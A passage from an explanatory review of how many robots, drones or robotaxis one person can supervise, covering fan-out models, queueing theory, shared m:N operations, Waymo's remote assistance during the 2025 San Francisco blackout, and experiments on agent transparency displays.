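The people and the controls were comparable throughout, but fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, varied sixfold with the robot and the terrain. In another race with many obstacles, where the screen showed only part of the maze at a time, fan-out for the planning robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0. An estimate of how many machines one person can supervise is of little use unless it specifies the machine, the surroundings and the display.

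Interaction time probably also grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two steps should take longer with more robots to check and more situations to remember. If each additional machine in the earlier example added two seconds to every interaction, the person could manage five machines instead of seven.

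Olsen and Wood's evidence that effort per robot grows with the number of robots is mixed. With the bouncing robots, people kept 4.4 moving when the robots were slow and 1.6 when they were fast, and the estimated effort per robot was nearly 40% higher at the larger number, as expected. With the simplest robots, the effort per robot was lower at the larger number. Olsen and Wood suggest that people who can barely keep one robot moving work differently, giving a stream of short commands with little planning.

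*On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010), which describes work with humanoid soccer robots, also criticises fan-out for assuming ideal conditions. In practice, for example, there are false alarms. If these lead the person in the example to make one unnecessary 10-second check on each machine in every 140-second cycle, each machine takes 30 seconds of attention, and there is time for only four.

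### What the robot can do and what the person expects

How long a person leaves a robot alone, called neglect time, depends on both the robot and the person, so a designer can't tell from a short neglect time which of them to work on. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time the robot can run by itself from the person's estimate of that time. The first sets the *potential* fan-out, the upper limit on how many robots one person can supervise. The *actual* fan-out falls further below this limit as the gap between the two times widens.

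The earlier example shows how an error in either direction reduces the number. The machine can run for 120 seconds and needs 20 seconds of help. A person who expects it to last only 60 seconds comes back too soon, spends 20 seconds of every 80 on each machine, and has time for four. A person who expects 180 seconds comes back a minute late. With seven machines, each would then stand idle for 60 seconds of every 200, so on average only about five would be working. (Perkins and colleagues have their own model, and these figures only apply the same idea to the basic formula.)

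In their experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports the same result from a different test in less predictable surroundings.

*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a computer game for such experiments, modelled on an escape room. The player sends robots to collect coloured keys and open a series of locks, and needs more than one robot to finish in time. In the first version, the player estimates how long each robot will work alone. The player can't watch the robots continuously, but sees projected paths and countdown timers based on those estimates. The software counts how many robots are active each second. The game lets researchers measure a person's expectation, which Olsen and Wood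 could only infer from videotape.

A model should fit better if it includes a measurement of the user's expectations. Predicting the fan-out of a machine that nobody has used yet is harder, because the designer has to guess how much people will trust it. In Perkins (2025), *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a dissertation covering three experiments, the match between a robot's ability and the person's attention, rather than autonomy alone, determined how many robots the person could handle. A company that doubles how long its robots can run unaided will therefore gain little if supervisors keep checking them as often as before.

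### Requests that arrive at random

Fan-out also doesn't account for several machines needing help at once. Three may need it in the same minute and none in the next five. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can model this uneven demand. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler at NASA apply it to one ground pilot managing several air taxis.

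They use the simplest standard model, known as M/M/1. Requests arrive at random at an average rate *λ*. One person answers them one at a time, and could answer *μ* per minute if continuously busy. The share of time the person is busy is *λ*/*μ*, and the average time from a request to the end of its answer is

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

For example, suppose that on average each aircraft makes a request every 10 minutes and an answer takes 30 seconds, so *μ* is 2 per minute.

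| Aircraft | Requests per minute | Person busy | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 14 | 1.4 | 70% | 1.7 minutes |
| 16 | 1.6 | 80% | 2.5 minutes |
| 19 | 1.9 | 95% | 10 minutes |

With 20 aircraft, requests arrive as fast as the person can answer them and the queue grows without limit, although the fan-out formula would allow 21 aircraft with a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 30 seconds. With 19, an aircraft would wait nine and a half minutes on average for an answer that takes 30 seconds. This may only be inconvenient for a routine request, but if the aircraft has a fault, the wait adds to the time the person needs to understand the problem, decide and act.

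The steep rise depends on the model's assumption that each machine keeps sending requests at the same rate while earlier ones wait. That is roughly true of an aircraft that keeps flying past checkpoints, but many ground robots stop until someone helps them. A stopped robot can't send another request, so requests slow down as the queue grows. If each of 19 robots sends a request 10 minutes after its last answer on average, the standard formula for this case gives an average time to an answer of 1.7 minutes instead of 10. Each robot still loses about 15% of its working time standing still.

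Saephan and Sadler took their figures from an earlier NASA simulation of air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. The pilot had to make seven radio calls to air traffic control during each northbound flight, such as to request departure or permission to cross an airport's airspace. The researchers timed 1,075 calls, which averaged about 14 seconds, and then simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each number of aircraft from 4 to 12.

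| Aircraft | Pilot busy with calls | Average time to complete a call, with waiting | Longest queue (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 20 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 25 seconds | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 32 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 44 seconds | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 70 seconds | 5.3 calls |

Earlier research suggests that people supervising several drones perform worse when they are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. The lower limit is consistent with the out-of-the-loop problem. To stay within these limits, a pilot should supervise six to ten of these air taxis, though Saephan and Sadler warn that the 40–70% range may not apply to this kind of work. Average workload also doesn't show how long a pilot works without a break. In one simulated run with 12 aircraft, the pilot handled calls continuously for eleven and a half minutes, while the longest such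 stretch in a run with four aircraft was 59 seconds.

The model overstates these waiting times because it assumes that calls vary in length far more than the real ones did. The usual correction would cut the average wait with 12 aircraft from 56 seconds to about 32. But the simulation also understates the waits by letting the pilot switch between aircraft instantly, which the researchers call unrealistic. At the simulated rate of calls, just three seconds of reorientation per call would raise the share of time the pilot is busy with 12 aircraft from 80% to about 97%. Leaving out reorientation is therefore probably the more serious simplification, and ten aircraft looks optimistic for a pilot who also has to watch the flights.

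### Does the number matter, or what the machines need?

The radio calls came from an experiment with 12 licensed pilots, who averaged about 5,000 hours of flying. Each managed either four or twelve air taxis, depending on the condition. They rated their workload significantly higher with twelve, close to the top of the scale. They often used the wrong call sign or radio frequency, even with four aircraft. Replacing some or all of the speech with typed messages did not significantly change their workload.

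Each additional air taxi also brought its own radio calls, so this result may reflect the added calls rather than the number of machines itself. A NASA working group on such operations has suggested that workload depends on the number of exceptions that need a person, not on the number of aircraft itself. An experiment can separate the two by varying one while holding the other fixed.

In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, the task became harder even though participants always had four drones. When the session contained 13 changes of plan instead of seven, the drones spent significantly more time both waiting in queues and going unnoticed.

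*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six of the people who supervise deliveries for the drone delivery company Wing. Oregon State University and Wing ran the study, partly to inform regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration. Each person supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas in two one-hour sessions, one with 25 to 30 drones in the air and one with 80 to 100. Both sessions included the same types of event: a crewed aircraft entering the area, two crewed aircraft at once, and bad weather.

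Adams and colleagues estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity, on a scale where 60 or more out of 100 counts as overload. They also asked participants to rate their workload and to answer questions about what was happening and what would happen next. Overall workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between conditions. Situation awareness was good to very good throughout. Unexpected events changed how often participants used their displays.

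The researchers go too far in concluding that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones mean worse performance. With six participants, only a large difference was likely to reach statistical significance. Everyone also did the session with more drones second, after an hour of practice, which could have hidden an increase in workload. The researchers expected to find no effect, and one of the partners sells the service. A larger experiment that varied the order of the sessions could address most of these problems.

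Still, the result is plausible and consistent with fan-out. Wing's drones fly their deliveries and respond to many surprises without help. Their supervisor mainly watches for other aircraft and bad weather, which takes about the same work for 100 drones as for 30. Because the drones almost never need individual attention, neglect time is very long and the formula allows one person to supervise a very large number. According to Saephan and Sadler, five US operators already had certificates by November 2024 for package deliveries in which a few pilots share responsibility for many drones.

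The experiments fit together if the person's workload has a shared part and a part that grows with the fleet:

share of time busy = (*a* + *bN*) × *s*

where *a* is the rate of events that concern the whole fleet, *b* is the rate of requests from each machine, *N* is the number of machines, and *s* is the average time per event or request. In the air taxi simulation, each aircraft needed a call about every three and a half minutes, so *b* was large and going from four aircraft to twelve overloaded the pilots. For the delivery drones *b* was close to zero, and tripling their number added little work. Cummings and Mitchell raised the rate of events and left *N* alone. The NASA working group is therefore right that requests drive workload, but wherever each machine makes requests, the number of machines multiplies them.

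The formula leaves out any burden from having more machines in view. *From One to Many* (2024), an experiment on robot swarms, tested for this burden by varying how many robots a person actively worked with. Participants felt that time passed more slowly, and felt less absorbed in the task, with one active robot than with several. Their sense of time varied little once there was more than one robot. This suggests that going from one robot to several changes the experience more than adding further robots does. But these findings concern how people felt, and a supervisor who feels absorbed in the task could still miss a fault.

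### When many machines need help at once

All these calculations treat each machine's requests as independent of the others'. A storm, a lost radio network or a faulty software update can make every machine ask for help in the same minute. In the earlier example, a person with ten aircraft is busy half the time and answers in one minute on average. If all ten call together, the last one gets its answer after five minutes, or after eight minutes in a fleet of 16. A fleet that one person can supervise comfortably on an ordinary day may therefore be too large during the disturbances that the person is there to handle.

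Designers can avoid the queue by letting the person act on the whole fleet at once. When bad weather arrived in the Wing simulation, participants were expected to pause operations, a single decision regardless of how many drones were flying. This works when the same response is safe for every machine, but less well if some have landed, some are low on power and one has a damaged sensor.

Perkins found a similar trade-off in his dissertation. Operators had to command robots in groups to manage large numbers of them, but they could then see less of what each robot was doing and had less control over it. If one drone out of a hundred ignored a command to pause, its supervisor might not notice.

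## Running many teams at the same time

An overloaded supervisor can share the work with other people instead of commanding machines in groups. NASA researchers call this *m:N operations* (read "m to N"), in which a small group of *m* people supervises a larger number *N* of machines. In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff treat it as an interim stage between one pilot per aircraft and fully autonomous flight. A free person can help a machine while a colleague is busy. But somebody has to decide who handles which machine, and people may have to take charge of a machine they haven't been following.

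### Sharing requests

In the earlier example, each aircraft makes a request every 10 minutes on average and an answer takes 30 seconds, so one person with 14 aircraft is busy 70% of the time. The table compares that person with groups in which whoever is free takes the next request, using the same kind of queueing model.

| Arrangement | Each person busy | Average wait before someone responds |
|---|---|---|
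| One person, 14 aircraft | 70% | 70 seconds |
| Two people share 28 aircraft | 70% | 29 seconds |
| Five people share 70 aircraft | 70% | 8 seconds |
| Five people share 70 aircraft, and each answer takes 10 seconds longer | 93% | 100 seconds |

Each person does the same amount of work in the first three rows, but the wait falls by almost nine-tenths because a request no longer waits for one person while another sits idle. However, someone who takes requests from any of 70 aircraft knows each one less well than someone who follows 14. If that adds 10 seconds to every answer, as in the last row, the shared queue is slower than five separate ones. Sharing therefore suits short questions that someone unfamiliar with the aircraft can understand quickly.

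Extra people also need something useful to do. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people direct simulated robots around a group of buildings to search for explosives. Sixteen worked alone, and the rest worked in teams of two who saw the same map and could send each other messages. In one version of the task, participants had six robots that helped them find bombs indoors. In the other, they also had eight robots that swept for mines outdoors.

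| Result after 20 minutes | One operator | Two operators together |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found (bombs-only version) | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Robots in use (bombs-only version) | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Mines found (bombs-and-mines version) | 28 | 30.5 |

Two operators found only 9% more mines than one. Whetten and colleagues explain the small gain by noting that there were only five buildings to search, and that the mines left after the entrances were cleared were scattered and hard to find. The second operator mostly helped by freeing attention for other tasks. In the version with mines, people in teams answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and they reported 27% less time pressure.

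A group needs spare attention when something goes wrong, even if it looks wasteful the rest of the time. The experiment included no disturbances, so it can't show how well the teams would have used their spare attention. In a later computer simulation, Whetten and colleagues found evidence that operators may be more effective when they work below full capacity.

Nobody assigned roles, and both people could command the same robot, which followed the most recent order. In many teams, one person gradually came to focus on the mines and the other on the bombs. The more unequally two partners used the mine-sweeping robots, the more mines their team found (a correlation of 0.89). This fits the idea that dividing the work helps, but there were only eight such teams. A team in which one person ran many mine-sweepers would also score high on both measures simply because it used more of them.

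### Handing a machine over

Sharing aircraft often means transferring one from pilot to pilot in mid-flight. In May 2022 Wolter and Davikoff asked 13 pilots, air traffic controllers and dispatchers to work through 25 imagined scenarios with large uncrewed cargo aircraft. The results are expert opinion, since the participants flew no aircraft, but they show where the difficulties are.

A pilot could stay with each aircraft from take-off to landing, as airline crews do. Handovers would then be rare, but one pilot's aircraft might be spread over several regions, each with its own weather and traffic. The alternative, which the researchers assumed, is to divide flights by phase and area, with different pilots for taxiing, the airspace around airports and cruising. Each pilot then knows one area well, but every flight involves handovers.

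For planned handovers, participants wanted pilots to sit in groups so that the next pilot could watch a flight before taking control. Some suggested that the previous pilot keep watching for a while afterwards. Others objected that this would occupy two people with one aircraft and limit how many aircraft the group could manage.

Unplanned handovers are harder. If one of a pilot's three aircraft had to divert around a storm, most participants would keep that aircraft and hand over the routine ones, because a colleague would need longer to understand a flight in trouble. They made an exception for complex airspace. A routine approach to a busy airport may take longer to explain than a problem at cruising altitude, so the pilot might keep the aircraft on approach and hand over the one with the problem.

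Participants also suggested software that tracks everyone's workload and lists colleagues who have time and know the area. A colleague should be able to review the flight before accepting it. Alternatively, a colleague could take over one demanding task for a while, and the original pilot would keep the aircraft. The group did not agree on when legal responsibility should pass from one pilot to the next.

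All these arrangements rely on a colleague with time to spare. Pilots who sit together and cover one region know its weather and traffic, but a storm there makes all of them busy at once. Some participants proposed standby pilots, who would solve that problem, but the idea got little support because pilots who mostly wait defeat the purpose of having fewer people than aircraft.

### One speaker at a time on the radio

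Adding pilots does not relieve a crowded radio channel, because only one person can speak at a time on an ordinary aviation frequency. In the NASA air taxi simulation, each aircraft needed a call about every three and a half minutes, and a call lasted about 14 seconds. At that rate, 15 aircraft would fill a single frequency. Spreading the aircraft over several frequencies relieves the crowding, but then two controllers may call the same pilot at once.

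A working group of government and industry experts, which NASA convened, identified this routine voice contact as a potential barrier to m:N operations. Lacher (2025), in *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, sets out the ideas of one of its subgroups, which asked whether such flights could need less air traffic control, or none. The proposal has three parts:

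- Uncrewed aircraft would fly much as pilots do under visual flight rules, in which pilots are largely responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. Technology would have to meet or exceed the safety of a pilot looking out of the window.
- Air traffic control would approve certain areas near airports in advance, so that an aircraft could use them without a separate conversation.
- An aircraft could switch from the shared group to a pilot of its own when it needed one.

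The first two parts would remove calls. That seems a better aim than replacing speech with text, since typed messages did not significantly change the air taxi pilots' workload. The third part brings back the handover problem, because a dedicated pilot has to be available and learn the situation quickly. Lacher presents all this as a collection of ideas. The subgroup reached no consensus and wants more research and testing before anyone makes a recommendation.

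### What remote staff may do for a robotaxi

Robotaxi companies already share remote staff among many cars on public roads, and the cars don't have to communicate with a controller. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent.

Each question goes to any free agent with the right certification, who answers it and returns to the pool. No agent looks after 43 particular cars, so that ratio isn't fan-out in the earlier sense. Not all 3,000 cars are driving at once, and the 70 agents include a US team that deals with collisions and the police. The fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Keeping the same ratio would take about 105 agents.

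In *remote assistance*, a distant person answers a vehicle's question while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In *remote driving*, the person steers. Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies in February 2026 which of these they use. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the freeway.

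Waymo's letter describes questions its cars send to agents, which range from whether the car is clean to how it could get around an obstacle. The car may reject the agent's advice or delay acting on it. In one case, an agent suggested a route and the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route. Waymo also writes that its cars settle the vast majority of their questions themselves before an agent replies.

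The table draws on the companies' letters and on the delays that Markey's office reported from those letters and later correspondence. A delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way, in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | What remote staff may do | May they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 |
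| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, reboot systems | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No, but a tool can move a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
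| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | No | At worst 333 ms |

Waymo's tool is for getting a stopped car off a fast road, and the company had never used it outside training. Tesla's staff have more authority, since they may take direct control once every other option has failed. Tesla argues that this is a faster way to move a badly placed car than waiting for someone to reach it. Delays also matter more under direct control, because a person who is steering needs to see where the car is now.

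### What the companies did not disclose

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, lists as its first finding that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the system drives, especially since the cars resolve most of them without help. May Mobility said that companies count differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional answered in part, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. These shares don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

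The companies have a point about comparisons. A car that asks for confirmation when it is already fairly sure will ask more often than a car that guesses, and may be safer. But judging whether 70 agents are enough requires knowing how often the cars ask and how much that varies from hour to hour.

Staffing figures alone don't show how often Waymo's cars ask agents for help. Waymo provides about 2,400 trips an hour, averaged over the week. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working without pause can give 8,400 an hour, or three and a half per trip. Based on the published figures, the cars could be asking anywhere from almost no questions to about three on every ride.

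Markey's office warns that Waymo's signal delay is two-thirds higher for agents abroad (250 ms) than for those in the US (150 ms), and that each company has in effect set its own safety limit. The office cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, but concedes that no research or federal standard gives a limit for remote assistance. The extra 100 ms is minor for a company whose agents only advise. A car at 40 km/h travels about one metre in that time, and the whole exchange takes several seconds anyway, during which the car keeps monitoring the road. The wait for a free agent can matter far more, and the companies' signal-delay figures don't include it.

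Every company said its vehicles would ignore unsafe suggestions from agents. But the report cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an agent and drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold driving licences from there. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or an agent without a US licence could explain the error, but it offers no evidence for either explanation.

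The accident investigators' finding is compatible with the companies' general claim but shows how narrow that claim is. A car can reject a route when its own sensors detect a cyclist there, but it may have no independent way to recognise a wrong answer when it relies on a person to interpret a situation. Acting on that answer would be the machine's version of an error of commission, and this error is most likely in the situations where the car most needs help.

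### When every car asks at once

If each of Waymo's 3,000 vehicles sends one question an hour that takes 30 seconds to answer, the questions would keep 25 of the 70 agents busy on average, leaving 45 free. If 500 extra questions arrived together, all 70 agents would need about 3.6 minutes to clear them, working on nothing else. If ordinary questions still occupied 25 agents, the other 45 would need about 5.6 minutes.

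A power cut would be worse, because a car that has crossed one junction without working lights soon reaches another. Suppose 800 cars are in the affected city and each needs help again five minutes after its last answer. The other 2,200 cars keep about 18 agents busy, which leaves 52 for the affected cars. That is too few to keep up, so each request takes about 2.7 minutes to answer for as long as the lights are out. As with the stopped robots earlier, the queue doesn't grow forever, but each affected car spends about a third of its time standing still.

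The company could clear the 500 questions within a minute, on top of ordinary work, with 275 agents, but about 250 of them would have little to do on a normal day. Taking half of the 800 cars off the road would reduce the workload to about 55 agents' worth and almost eliminate the wait. Better software could have a similar effect by reducing how often the cars send questions. Zoox's letter describes a plan of this kind, in which the company tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more people or transfers work to another centre.

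A backlog from a surge can clear once the surge passes, but it keeps growing if machines produce work faster than people can check it every day. Suppose AI programs on a software team write 60 code changes a day and five engineers can each review ten. After 20 working days, 200 changes are waiting. Unlike a stopped car, a program that writes code can keep working without waiting for an answer, so the team has to slow the programs down, automate some of the checking or accept changes that nobody has read.

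### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

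Waymo was slow to publish numbers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a regulator's meeting in January, the company's representative refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. A Waymo filing to the same regulator lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the peak of the outage. The regulator's definition covers only stops in which the car could not go on without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

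Those are stops, and one car could have stopped several times. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis", but Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* reports that the company had only somewhat more than 800 in the whole Bay Area. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* correctly describes the same data as stoppages.

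The figures fit Waymo's explanation. Nearly all the cars eventually moved off, as they would if they had been waiting for an answer. If they had been broken, many more would have needed towing. The assumed example also predicts typical delays of more than two minutes. But Waymo has not published the number of requests, the length of the waits or the number of agents on duty that day, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the stopping came from the backlog and how much from the traffic jams.

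Stopping is a sensible fallback for a single unsure car, but many cars stopping at once block the road. SFCTA reports that someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. Waymo told the city that the surge had also slowed its answers on that line. The hotline was a poor backup because the event that stopped the cars also overloaded the people who could have helped clear them.

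Some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that an operator may have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the operator treats every car as a separate case. If five cars are stopped in a line, all waiting for answers, answering the four at the back first doesn't get any of them moving. A good queue would put the front car first, even if its request came last.

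Waymo also kept taking passengers for some time. At 4 p.m. the company said it was still serving the city, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, and the company suspended service about ten minutes later. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. An earlier pause would probably have shortened the queue, as in the example, though parking hundreds of cars in a gridlocked city also takes time.

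Missy Cummings, whose drone experiment measured how long machines wait for attention, wants the US government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She said this in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), where Koopman added that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, and extra remote agents couldn't help cars that had lost their connection.

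Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of questions. It updated the software to account for regional power cuts and to make cars cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the city that it now ranks problems by urgency and gives hotline staff more training, but it would not say when it would add capacity or how many remote staff it has per vehicle. The regulator's staff asked for its procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions, and Waymo supplied them in May 2026, according to a letter by Huneycutt (2026), an official at the regulator.

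An update for power cuts does little for other problems. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that on 4 July 2026 Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked roads for hours. Remote help cannot move a car with an empty battery. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service there in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. That month it also recalled its whole fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human drivers make such mistakes individually.

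### Who the ratio leaves out

Military swarms have reached much higher ratios of vehicles to operators than robotaxis. In OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, one person controlled 174 vehicles (84 in the air and 90 on the ground) during a field experiment in November 2021. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that the operator chose tactics for the swarm and software broke each one down into actions for individual vehicles.

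If robots work independently and each needs its own commands, controlling twice as many takes a person twice the effort. If the person has to coordinate them by hand, for example when two robots push the corners of a box, the effort grows faster than the number of robots. A single command to the whole swarm avoids both problems, provided the software can handle the coordination.

The ratio of 174 to one counts only the person giving commands. The developers, mostly from the defence company Northrop Grumman, also configured and maintained more than 250 vehicles, and that work grows with the size of the swarm even if the work of commanding it doesn't. An army that based its staffing on this ratio would have too few people to keep the vehicles running.

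Waymo's figure of 43 vehicles per agent has the same limitation. In its letter, Waymo describes the agents as a relatively small part of the staff who support the fleet, alongside mechanics, depot workers and others. During the power cut, people had to go out and move a few dozen cars, and in at least two cases the city's emergency crews did it.

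## What the interface must show and what it costs

A person who commands 174 vehicles, or who helps a robotaxi from another continent, knows only what a screen shows them. The interface has to show the machine's state, planned actions and confidence level, let the person redirect the machine, and alert them when something needs attention. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) cites a US Defense Science Board report that lists low observability, predictability and directability among the barriers to trust in autonomous systems.

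*Observability* means the person can see what the machine is doing and why. *Predictability* means they can tell what it will do next, and *directability* means they can change what it does. The three depend on one another. Suppose a planning program chooses a route that satisfies three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one no longer matters. The operator can tell the program to drop that constraint only if the display shows that the program used it.

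Getting the person's attention is a separate problem. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) cites a distinction between *compliance* (acting when an alert sounds) and *reliance* (taking no precautions when none does). Frequent false alarms reduce compliance. Reliance is dangerous when the machine can fail without raising an alert, as the software pilot did in Cooke's simulated cyber attack.

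### The transparency model level by level

Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory wanted a guide to what a display should contain. They took the human factors researcher Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what comes next) and matched each to a level of information about the machine. The table applies their model to the earlier example of an uncrewed aircraft running low on fuel.

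| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goals and proposed actions | "Leaving patrol in ten minutes" |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it considered | "Headwind has raised fuel use" |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, and how uncertain that is | "Patrol uncovered for 15 minutes, longer if the wind rises" |

In Endsley's account, each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues treat their three levels as separate kinds of information, and a display need not always include all of them. A pilot with a few seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and the likely outcome.

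The aim is for people to accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which in the earlier formula means a high *d*. Chen and colleagues therefore didn't expect transparency always to increase trust, since users should trust a machine less if the display reveals that it is unreliable. They expected extra information to add to workload because people have to read it.

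The original model covers observability and predictability much better than directability, because all its information flows from the machine to the person. The 2018 article adds a flow in the other direction, giving the machine information about the person's goals, reasoning and share of the work. The experiments that follow mostly tested the one-way version.

### Tests with operators of several vehicles

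The best-known test is *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), by Mercado and colleagues. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. On every mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second. The recommendation was wrong on three of every eight missions because it did not account for outside information such as the commander's intentions.

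The first display gave only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and suitability. The third also listed uncertainties, including how fog would affect speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, reports how often participants accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. The last two columns are derived from those rates.

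| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Right choices overall | Agent reliability above which blind acceptance does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 70% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 84% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainties | 89% | 81% | 86% | 88% |

Showing reasons helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Showing uncertainties barely changed how often they accepted good advice, but raised their rejection of bad advice by 14 points. Neither addition measurably increased workload or response time.

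A participant who accepted every recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time, so people improved on the agent with all three displays. But this agent was wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate. If people accept a share *a* of good advice and reject a share *c* of bad advice, they do better than blind acceptance only while the agent's reliability is below

*c* / (*c* + 1 − *a*)

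The last column applies the same acceptance and rejection rates to an agent that is right 95% of the time. With the fullest display, people would make the right choice 89% of the time, six points below what they would get by accepting all the advice. People would presumably accept more advice from a better agent, so this is not a forecast. But it shows that a display that works well with a poor agent needs to be tested again with a good one.

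The experiment's design also favoured transparency in two ways. Participants had information that the agent had not taken into account, like the person who understood the lift bell in Trautman's example. According to Bhaskara, the supporting information was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A real machine that misreads a situation may display inaccurate supporting information along with a wrong recommendation.

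Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar task, in which operators defended a base with a team of vehicles. The 2018 article describes their experiment as a replication in which the fullest display again gave the best performance without increasing workload. But this time people took significantly longer to respond as the display showed more information.

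In a third experiment that the article describes, people watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its state better when the display showed the robot's predictions as well as its reasons. Adding uncertainties brought no measurable further benefit to these people, who only had to follow what the robot was doing, although it was the most useful addition for people who had to catch bad plans.

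### When more information does not help

Adding a small detail to an explanation can undo its benefit. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied complacency in people who guided a convoy while a program suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion, another also saw the reason, such as dense fog, and a third also saw how old the fog report was.

Bhaskara reports that people who saw the reason accepted significantly fewer bad suggestions than either of the other groups. The age of the report was hard to interpret, since an hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog had cleared or thickened. The group that did best also reported the least trust in the program, which fits Chen and colleagues' warning that trust is not the goal.

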